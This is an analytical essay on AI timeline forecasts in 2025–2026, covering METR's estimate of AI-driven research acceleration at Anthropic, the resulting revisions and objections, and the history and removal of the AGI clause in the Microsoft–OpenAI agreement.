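Forecasting errors are better evidence when their subjects are less closely related. One of the ten predictions scored in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) was an 80% chance that, at the end of the year, AI would still be unable to play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old without special help. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of the games in May after months of play, and in June the newer model Fable finished another in about 50 hours. The revenue forecasts are also partly independent of the benchmarks, because customers pay for work they find useful rather than test scores.

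Hindsight is harder to correct for. Todd's figures from March 2025 illustrated a trend and were not formal forecasts, and Todd decided later which had been on track. Two of the five formal forecasts fell outside Todd's range, both much too slow. If those were 80% ranges, chance alone would produce at least two misses out of five about 26% of the time, assuming the forecasts were independent. Praising Schmidt is difficult to justify for a similar reason, because many prominent people make predictions about AI, and a reviewer who looks back after a surprise will usually find someone who predicted it.

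Even with these corrections, forecasters mostly underestimated what AI could do in 2025 and 2026. The evidence is strongest in mathematics, where two separate groups wrote down their forecasts well before the results, and 2054 is a poor estimate even after allowing for the statistical objections. But mathematics is also unusually favorable to AI because a computer can check the answer. This evidence falls well short of showing that forecasters made the same error about every other kind of work, or that every AGI forecast should move earlier by decades.

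### Forecasts that nobody can score

Nathan Benaich, of the investment firm Air Street Capital, publishes the *State of AI Report* each autumn with predictions for the next twelve months, and grades the previous year's. In October 2026 he judged two of the last ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong, according to Lee. That is a score of 20%, or 45% if each partly correct prediction counts as half.

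Benaich's stated rule is that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. His prediction about AI agents that shop for people was easy to grade because it set numerical thresholds. Such agents exist, but he marked the prediction wrong because they had reached neither 5% of large retailers' online sales nor $5 billion in advertising. The prediction that AI would make a scientific discovery was vaguer and harder to grade. A month after the Navier–Stokes proof, he called that prediction only partly correct, because people disagree about how far AI had worked on its own from start to finish.

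The 2026 report makes nine new predictions. Lee thinks some will be easy to check, such as new card-payment rules for disputes over purchases by AI agents. Others are less clear. Benaich predicts that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on new models, given the same time and computing power, but doesn't specify what would count as winning.

The last prediction is just "AGI 2027". The report supports it with evidence of rapid progress, including company figures that put the share of Anthropic's model research and development led by Claude at less than 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. But the prediction comes without a definition of AGI, so readers could disagree at the end of 2027 about whether it had come true, and Benaich would have no rule for settling the disagreement.

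Lee suggests that leaving AGI undefined may be more honest, because any definition would decide the result in advance. A strict one would make 2027 look absurd, and a loose one would mean AGI is already here. This defense seems too generous. The LEAP panel's definition is debatable, but anyone who dislikes it can see what the panelists were forecasting and adjust for the difference. Benaich could still make his prediction testable by adopting that definition, or one of his own, and naming someone to judge the result before the end of 2027.

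## The revisions of November 2026

In November 2026 several other forecasters, like Benaich, named 2027 or a nearby year, and most described what they expected in more detail. Many were reacting to METR's study of a single company, Anthropic.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimates how much AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, though METR didn't have unrestricted access to the models,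 according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or near 3 times as fast.

The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

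The result depends a good deal on analytical choices. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the acceleration may not be real.

Unreleased models also affect the estimate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the "thezvi" who dismissed the 2116 date for full automation of labor, discusses this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Adding Anthropic's most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which the company had published with an earlier model, to 1.9. The internal models make it hard to believe that Anthropic made one jump,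 with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace, as someone who looked only at public models could argue.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. Readers can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.

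Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, since a competitor would gain a lot from knowing which methods had worked. The redactions leave the public with METR's judgment and one benchmark index, and the index alone is compatible with almost no acceleration.

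METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future by criticizing redactions.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. Its public risk report in August described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's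 early warning threshold.

### How much faster researchers must be working

The AI Futures Project published its response on November 10. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's figures that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Two simple calculations give about that number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is

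1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The other calculation starts from the rounder factor of two and assigns 80% of it to AI on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. METR's uncertainty about the overall factor also applies to AI's contribution. Under the first calculation, an overall factor of 1.3 would mean a speed-up of 1.24 from AI, and a factor of 3 would mean 2.6.

A speed-up of 1.7 may sound modest, but researchers must be working much more than 1.7 times as fast to produce it. Cotra explains why, using METR's overall factor of two. Progress in AI comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power for training. Let *s* be the normal growth rate from software and *c* the normal growth rate from computing. If total growth doubles while growth in computing stays the same, software has to supply

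2(s + c) − c = 2s + c

which is 2 + *c*/*s* times its usual rate. That is 3 times if software and computing normally contribute equally, and 2.5 times if software contributes twice as much. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of 2 to 3.

Better software requires both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows at its usual rate, labor has to increase by the square of the software factor, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes more labor every month. Cotra's guess for the present is about 10 times, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day.

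This explains why the AI Futures Project was so surprised. Kokotajlo's estimates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a coding uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, would have given an uplift by November of

1 + (2 − 1) × 2^(3/5) ≈ 2.5

and only for coding. Applying Cotra's first two steps to a speed-up of 1.7 requires all research labor to go four to six times as far, even before allowing for harder ideas. Kokotajlo's version of the model was the most aggressive in the group, and it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November.

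He might have been less surprised if he had trusted Anthropic's employees more. Their average estimate of the speed-up was already 4 in April, and by October informal polls on the company's internal chat gave a figure of 12.

### What each forecasting method gives

Lifland and colleagues concentrate on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They used several methods to estimate when it will arrive:

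| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| The group's existing model, using only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending how much each point on the capabilities index adds to AI's usefulness in research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
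| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending employees' estimates of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from running the old model many times and keeping only the simulations in which AI's speed-up matches METR's figure. Unlike most of the simpler methods, the model also allows for AI speeding up its own improvement after November. But the simulations kept are very unlikely under the model's own assumptions. Their settings come from the edges of the ranges the forecasters chose, where they probably had least reason to think hard about whether the numbers were sensible. Requiring the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well gives a later date, because it rules out many in which AI was improving even faster.

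The research taste method assumes that AI's judgment about experiments keeps improving at its recent pace, with no further boost from automation. It gives July 2027, or September once it allows for uncertainty about the settings. This is probably the most informative row in the table, since it shows that the new dates don't depend on a runaway feedback loop.

The method based on the capabilities index gives December if employees' estimates of their own speed-up are right, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago, which would mean the whole speed-up came in the past year. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence rather than SAR. It gives a date about a year away, but only on the assumption that software improvements alone can sustain ever faster progress. Lifland and colleagues infer that SAR would then come in 2027.

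The latest date, mid-2028, relies on self-reports. The group thinks employees may be exaggerating, but also that assuming steady exponential growth may be too cautious.

These methods are less independent than the six separate dates suggest, because nearly all of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. An error about what is happening at Anthropic would therefore affect most of the dates.

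All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast dates were the earliest in the group, gave SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

The update describes TED-AI in two different ways. The summary describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, while a later passage requires AI to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. A system could do the work of every ordinary lawyer and still be worse than the best ones, so a reader who relies on the first description may expect the milestone sooner.

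The authors also looked for reasons why their model had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain mistakes.

### Objections to the new dates

Tadepalli (2026) gives the most detailed reply in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli had first written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with it over the following weeks.

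One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, but not in the computing used for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to give them more chips, so Anthropic probably did. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubling the growth rate of experimental computing speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 even if AI gives no extra help. Cotra assumed that this computing stayed on trend when she arrived at her figure of 10. If it grew faster, AI may be contributing much less than METR thinks.

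Tadepalli also finds the implied gains in labor hard to believe. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. The 98% fits an assumption that research speed rises with the square root of headcount. A sevenfold speedup would then be equivalent to having 49 (7²) times as many researchers, so one researcher in 49 with the models could match the full staff without them.

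OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumption, the implied gain in speed is only

1 / √0.6 ≈ 1.3

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the answer measures what newer models add to GPT-5.2, which is already a useful assistant, rather than what AI adds to working without it. OpenAI's researchers may also get less from AI than Anthropic's do. But these differences don't easily explain a gap as wide as that between 1.3 and 12. Asking for a multiple may also encourage exaggeration. Tadepalli suspects that people who say they are 12 times as productive would hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive.

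Anthropic's figures on automation point to a lower number too. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. If those tasks took up a quarter of people's time and now take none, the staff's labor goes

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as far. To reach a factor of 10, people would have to do the other 74% of the work more than seven times as fast. AI certainly helps with that work as well, and Claude's share has probably grown since August, so the true figure should be well above 1.35. Still, a factor of 10 looks high for a company where people were leading three-quarters of the research a few months earlier.

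Google DeepMind rejoined the leading AI companies with its Gemini 4 models, which is also evidence against METR's picture. If better internal AI were now the main source of progress, the companies with the best internal AI should be pulling ahead of the others, as Tadepalli had expected. OpenAI and Anthropic may still have a large lead in models they haven't released.

Tadepalli's last main point is about what happens after SAR. METR studied how fast AI is taking over AI research, and its report contains no evidence about whether an AI that can do AI research would soon produce systems that beat top experts in medicine or law. People who expect AGI to take decades often think that collecting data in such fields will hold AI back. They could accept all of METR's findings without changing their forecasts. This objection applies much more strongly to the TED-AI forecast than to the SAR forecast.

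METR also published some evidence for caution. On November 20 it reported that models couldn't design a useful new evaluation, and according to Newsroom America they also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate and judging arguments are a large part of being a good researcher. METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest. Replacing the best human researchers would also require the abilities that were weakest in these tests.

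In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts more of METR's account. Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research completely, and moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

The second depends on a loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, the labor increases total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first step is much stronger than expected. They are less informative about the middle one. A twofold speed-up from added labor, without a shortage of computing power, would refute economists who expected such a shortage to stop progress almost at once, but the shortage could still come later. Tadepalli's point about experimental computing weakens even this inference, since Anthropic may have avoided a shortage by buying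 more chips. Davidson notes that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should conclude instead that ordinary research effort now produces more progress than it used to, which would also bring the forecast dates forward.

By November 18, Davidson had added the condition "if we take the METR report at face value" to the case for shorter timelines.

### Whether the revision was reasonable

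The size of the AI Futures Project's revision doesn't show that anything went wrong, because forecasters should change their minds a lot when they learn that something they gave a 4% chance has happened. The group has also revised its forecasts in both directions, with Kokotajlo and Lifland both moving their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026.

The test is harder for Lifland than for Kokotajlo. In August Lifland gave the Automated Coder, which should come before SAR, a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. Linear interpolation gives about 18% by the end of 2027. Three months later he considered the harder milestone more likely than not by the same date. His odds therefore rose from at most 18:82 to at least 50:50, which is a factor of

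(50 / 50) / (18 / 82) ≈ 4.6

To justify this, the new evidence had to be at least 4.6 times as likely in a world where SAR arrives in 2027 as in a world where it doesn't. Suppose METR would report roughly a doubling 60% of the time in a world on course for SAR in 2027. It could then do so no more than

60% / 4.6 ≈ 13%

of the time in all other worlds. Those include worlds where METR measured badly, where extra chips caused most of the acceleration, and where AI really did double the pace but has trouble with research judgment for another three years. Put that way, 13% seems too low. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence besides METR's report, but they call the report the biggest single source of the change. The public evidence supports a substantial move towards earlier dates. It is harder to see how it supports making 2027 the most probable outcome for every member of a group whose median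 dates for automated coding had ranged from 2027 to 2030.

Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people should have revised their forecasts sooner. Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly. About six weeks before METR's report, it published an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times with its Opus 5.5 model. Greenblatt had nevertheless expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. By the averaging rule, forecasters should have adjusted part of the way after each announcement, leaving only a small revision for November.

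The revisions have a reasonable defense. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a skeptic might have given its claims about its own progress half weight until someone independent had checked them. METR's check would then have been new information, even though its number was nearly the same as Anthropic's. But this defense works only for people who had already given the claims some weight, and those claims had very little weight in a model that put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 below 4%.

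Mowshowitz's forecast falls between those of the AI Futures Project and Tadepalli. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people have started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He would be surprised if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028.

Anthropic's formal threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic agreed in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The people who can read the redacted pages were therefore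 less willing than some outsiders to say that AI had already doubled the pace.

### Other forecasters in the same weeks

Sentinel, a professional forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article about experts who changed their minds as AI sped up AI research. The new date is about a year later than the AI Futures Project's date for SAR.

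Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many of the people building AI, instead gave progress in mathematics as a major reason for expecting superintelligence sooner. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put it at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In mathematics, AI had gone from a useful assistant to solving famous problems within months, and Patel thought AI research could go the same way.

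Mathematical results are public and a computer can check the proofs, so this evidence doesn't depend on METR's judgment or on what Anthropic chose to redact. But it has the same weakness as the benchmark index, because AI can easily check whether it is right in mathematics too. An AI researcher who picks an unpromising line of work may not find out until an expensive experiment has failed. Patel's argument is therefore more convincing about the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics than about the parts that depend on taste.

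Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a slower transition, debated the question on Patel's podcast on November 27. His median date for full automation was 2040, but he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two figures are consistent if most of the remaining possibilities involve long delays. Journalists could report his forecast as "2040" or as "a one-in-five chance within about two years", which would give readers very different impressions.

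Erdil's 20% is also high compared with the LEAP panel's forecast. In the spring, the median expert's answers implied a 20% chance that the panel would agree by 2039 that AGI existed. Erdil, one of the more cautious people in the November debates, gave the same probability to a more demanding achievement with a deadline ten years earlier. The LEAP question includes the time experts would need to reach agreement, which accounts for part of this difference but probably not for a whole decade.

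Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the same day as the AI Futures Project's update. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI's effects on the economy would take decades. In the new essay, the three authors call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this leads to superintelligence. They still expect people and organizations to set the pace of AI's effects, because firms, courts and hospitals change more slowly than software.

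They gave no date, and METR's finding doesn't contradict them, because a company could double its rate of progress while most offices carried on as before. They also describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. Kapoor told reporters that he wasn't surprised when METR's November tests found models weak at open-ended work. They disagree with the AI Futures Project about whether AI will close that gap soon and whether closing it would change the world quickly. A year of rapid progress on benchmarks can't settle either question.

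The new forecasts are about many different things:

| Forecaster | Earlier view | View in November 2026 | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Even chance before 2029 | Likely in 2027 | An AI workforce that beats the best human AI researchers |
| Sentinel | 2031 | About 2028 | Superhuman AI |
| Patel | Most of a decade away or more | By 2030 | AI that matches the best experts in every field |
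| Erdil | – | Median of 2040 | Full automation |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Decades (Kapoor and Narayanan) | No date | AI's effects on society |

None of the milestones in the table is called AGI. Mowshowitz lists other events that people may mean by their timelines, including the point after which human decisions no longer matter and the point at which everyone is dead. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, which is a forecast about control as well as ability.

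It is easier to say what evidence would count for or against an AI that can replace a research team than for or against AGI. But the more specific terms make November's dates harder to compare with those from AI Impacts, LEAP or Metaculus, and the use of these terms has begun to shift too. In January the AI Futures Project said that its dates for AGI referred to TED-AI. In November Tadepalli described the group's forecast for TED-AI as a prediction of superintelligence. Anyone who read only the two labels would think the group had gone from predicting AGI to predicting something far beyond it, when it had only changed the date for the same milestone.

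## What AI companies called their goal, and AGI as a contract term

By November 2026, several AI companies had spent about two years trying out names other than "AGI" for what they hoped to build. The choice of name mattered most to OpenAI, because some of its rights and Microsoft's under their agreement depended on whether AGI had arrived.

### New names for the same goal

Amodei chose "powerful AI" over "AGI" in his essay of October 2024. The reasons he gave there for having said little about AI's benefits probably explain some of his dislike of the older term. He was put off by people who talked about the world after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thought that talk of uploaded minds and space exploration made the subject seem unreal to most people.

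Altman kept using the term a little longer. In January 2025 he wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). The sentence continued "as we have traditionally understood it", and in the same post he wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. In an April court filing, OpenAI (2025) still described its "one mission" since 2015 as ensuring that AGI benefits all humanity. In August, Altman told the television channel CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term".

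Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, had earlier committed the company to "building full general intelligence". In July 2025 he published a letter about "personal superintelligence", which would help each user pursue their own goals. Microsoft announced in November that it was working on "humanist superintelligence". Others began to speak of "superintelligences" that each cover one field, which is a much looser use of the word.

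Most of the new names describe a goal at least as ambitious as AGI. Amodei's "powerful AI" is a demanding standard, and superintelligence, as usually defined, is well beyond AGI. The old term also remained in use. Goldman notes that executives at Anthropic and DeepMind still called themselves "AGI-pilled", and Legg was forecasting "minimal AGI" that December.

### How little the quotations prove

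The evidence for a shift in vocabulary is thin, although Goldman called the change a "wholesale vibe shift". Of the article's four best-known examples, only Altman clearly changed his mind about the word. The others are Eric Schmidt, the AI researcher Andrew Ng and David Sacks, then the US government's AI czar. Schmidt said in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years and later urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI, which is a change of priorities more than of wording. Ng and Sacks called AGI "overhyped", but Goldman quotes no earlier enthusiasm from either.

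Counts of the term "AGI" would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published any for company filings, research papers, news or searches. The published counts are of "AI" instead. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the share of company annual reports mentioning AI rose from 19.8% in 2020 to 65.5% in 2025. *Earnings calls citing 'AI' surge in 2025 as 'uncertainty' mentions fade* (Estrada, 2025) reports that mentions of AI on earnings calls also surged in 2025.

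Even a count of "AGI" would be easy to misread, because people were talking much more about AI in general. Suppose companies mention AI 1,000 times one year, including 50 mentions of AGI, and 3,000 times the next, including 90 of AGI. Mentions of AGI have risen by 80%, but their share of all AI mentions has fallen from 5% to 3%. A researcher would also have to read the passages, since the count would include Altman's remark that the term isn't useful.

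### The clause in the Microsoft agreement

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI said at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", a phrase that Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, takes as the clause's first public trace. The contract itself became public in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, it runs to 36 pages and defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does. The terms changed several times:

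| Terms | Test for AGI | Who decides | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Microsoft loses rights to later models |
| 2023, as reported | The same, plus the ability to earn about $100 billion for early investors | OpenAI | Microsoft loses rights to later models, though perhaps not before 2030 |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Microsoft loses its revenue share, exclusivity and rights to research methods |
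| April 2026 | None announced | Nobody | Nothing announced |

Under the first version, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring AGI, as GeekWire describes from court documents. Microsoft had no seat on that board and, as one of its executives testified, "zero voting rights". The definition gave Microsoft little protection, because nobody could show that a declaration was wrong without first settling what "most economically valuable work" meant. But OpenAI had a strong reason not to use this power, since it depended on Microsoft for money and computing. Microsoft's investment eventually reached about $13 billion.

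In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a stricter test in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the charter's definition, so a profitable product that didn't also meet that definition wouldn't have counted.

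The profit test made an early declaration much harder. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Even at $5 billion a year, it would have taken twenty years to make $100 billion. The test also protected Microsoft, one of the investors due that money, because OpenAI's systems would have had to be able to earn enough to pay Microsoft its full return before OpenAI could take the technology away. The companies could still have disagreed about whether the test was met, because it required only the ability to earn $100 billion. OpenAI could have pointed to a forecast of future sales that Microsoft disputed.

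By mid-2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were openly at odds. Altman believed that OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could achieve it, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarized by Futurism. Each man's opinion suited his company's interests, though both may have been sincere. Nadella had also said that the real test should be the world economy growing by 10% a year. That test is far harder to meet than the charter's, and under it AI could do nearly everyone's job for decades without Microsoft losing any rights under the contract. The LEAP panel's experts thought growth that fast was unlikely in advanced economies even after rapid AI progress.

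Microsoft was reportedly trying to get the clause removed and had considered walking away from the talks. It had a strong position because OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. A large investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing that change by the end of 2025.

### The expert panel and the end of the trigger

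Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on October 28, 2025. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier (Microsoft, 2025). These terms removed most of the risk that an early declaration posed to Microsoft. The companies didn't announce who would choose the panel or what evidence it would need.

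A declaration would still have been worth a lot to OpenAI. OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, and the payments would have stopped once the panel verified AGI. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion, so the saving would have been at least

0.20 × $20 billion = $4 billion a year

and would have grown with revenue. Microsoft would have lost somewhat less than OpenAI gained, because it owned 27% of OpenAI. If each dollar that OpenAI kept made the company worth a dollar more, Microsoft's net loss would have been about

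(1 − 0.27) × $4 billion ≈ $2.9 billion a year

Microsoft would also have lost its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise have kept through 2030. The agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own, but limited the computing power it could use if it relied on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had one small reason to welcome a declaration of AGI by OpenAI, because it would have ended that limit.

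Under the old terms, Microsoft had to worry that a casual claim to have built AGI might lead to a formal declaration. With the panel in place, such a claim had no effect unless OpenAI made a formal declaration and the panel's outside experts agreed with it. When Altman said on a podcast late in 2025 that "we built AGI", Microsoft's payments and rights did not change.

Reuters compares the clause to early catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a disaster such as a hurricane. Vague terms led to years of lawsuits over what the bonds covered, so the industry moved to conditions that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, drug companies may make part of a purchase price depend on whether regulators approve a drug by a certain date. An expert panel is better than letting one side decide, but its decision is still much closer to an opinion than to a measurement.

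In February 2026, after Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later they dropped the AGI condition from their agreement. Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that OpenAI would keep paying it the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's license through 2032 became non-exclusive, and OpenAI became free to sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI condition was gone.

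They are probably right, though the April announcement doesn't mention the rights to research methods, which had also depended on the panel's decision. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. The new terms depend on a calendar date and a sum of money, which are easy to check, so they are closer to a modern catastrophe bond. Under these terms, OpenAI saves nothing on the payments by declaring AGI, and Microsoft has much less reason to deny that it has been reached.

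AGI may still be a term in OpenAI's contracts. The Information reported that a large part of Amazon's investment could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. If so, OpenAI would again have a financial reason to say that AGI had arrived, this time to bring money in rather than to stop it from going out. After the same investment, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop when it reaches AGI. His comment is hard to reconcile with the report unless AGI would trigger Amazon's funding rather than end it.

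### Toner's case against the word

Helen Toner, a policy researcher, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when the board could still have ended Microsoft's access to new OpenAI technology by declaring AGI. In a 2026 essay, she argues that the term is no longer useful. People who use it may mean AI that matches humans or AI that exceeds them, at most tasks or all tasks, and they may or may not count physical work. Some definitions are based on economic value and others on how efficiently a system learns new skills. OpenAI itself has used two definitions, the one in its charter and "generally smarter than humans".

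Toner thinks these differences wouldn't have mattered much if AI had improved evenly, because it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. But AI's abilities are "jagged", meaning that it is far better at some things than at others. If AI mastered ten skills one at a time, every two years from 2022 to 2040, it would have most of them (six) in 2032 and all ten in 2040. Two people whose definitions of AGI differed only in requiring "most" or "all" of the skills would then disagree for eight years about whether it existed. If AI mastered all ten within the same two years, they would disagree for two years at most.

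Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. When AI was far from it, people could use the term and understand each other, as they do with words like "justice". Now AI is inside the cloud, where it meets some people's definitions but falls well short of others'. Toner would have dropped the term in 2022, because the first ChatGPT was already general in a way that earlier systems weren't.

The essay recommends different replacements for different purposes. Someone who expects the world to change suddenly should name the development they expect to cause this, such as AI that does all AI research, AI that is as adaptable as people, AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips, or AI that is conscious. Someone who only means that AI has a long way to go can say so, or can use "superintelligence", which is also fuzzy but still refers to something well in the future. For people who expect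 radical change, Toner also likes very concrete milestones, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year.

One reader replied that "superintelligence" was already acquiring new and misleading definitions too. The names companies gave their goals in 2025 support this objection. "Personal superintelligence" sounds more like a product than like AI that is far smarter than humans at nearly everything. If people abandon each term once companies have stretched its meaning, they will probably soon have to abandon its replacement too.

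The best reason to keep the term "AGI" is to hold companies accountable. OpenAI raised billions of dollars to build AGI and told a court that its one mission was to make AGI benefit everyone. If the word means nothing, nobody can ask whether the company has reached its goal or kept its promise. More specific milestones also make forecasts harder to compare, as the new dates of November 2026 showed. The LEAP panel's definition has faults, but it shows that forecasters can use the term clearly.

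Toner's argument is strongest against uses of "AGI" without a definition, as in Benaich's "AGI 2027". Most people who use the term in interviews and speeches don't define it either, and Toner is probably right that they would communicate better without the term.

### Why the companies changed their language

The simplest explanation for the retreat from "AGI" is that the term was vague, and Altman's own remark suggests this. As models improved, people could no longer ignore the question of what counted as AGI. But the timing fits less well, because Altman made the remark in August 2025, around the release of GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. Goldman attributes the retreat to that disappointment and a wider fear that progress was slowing. On that account, companies dropped the term because their models weren't good enough, rather than because better models had exposed its vagueness.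 The charter's definition was also just as vague in January, when Altman used the term confidently.

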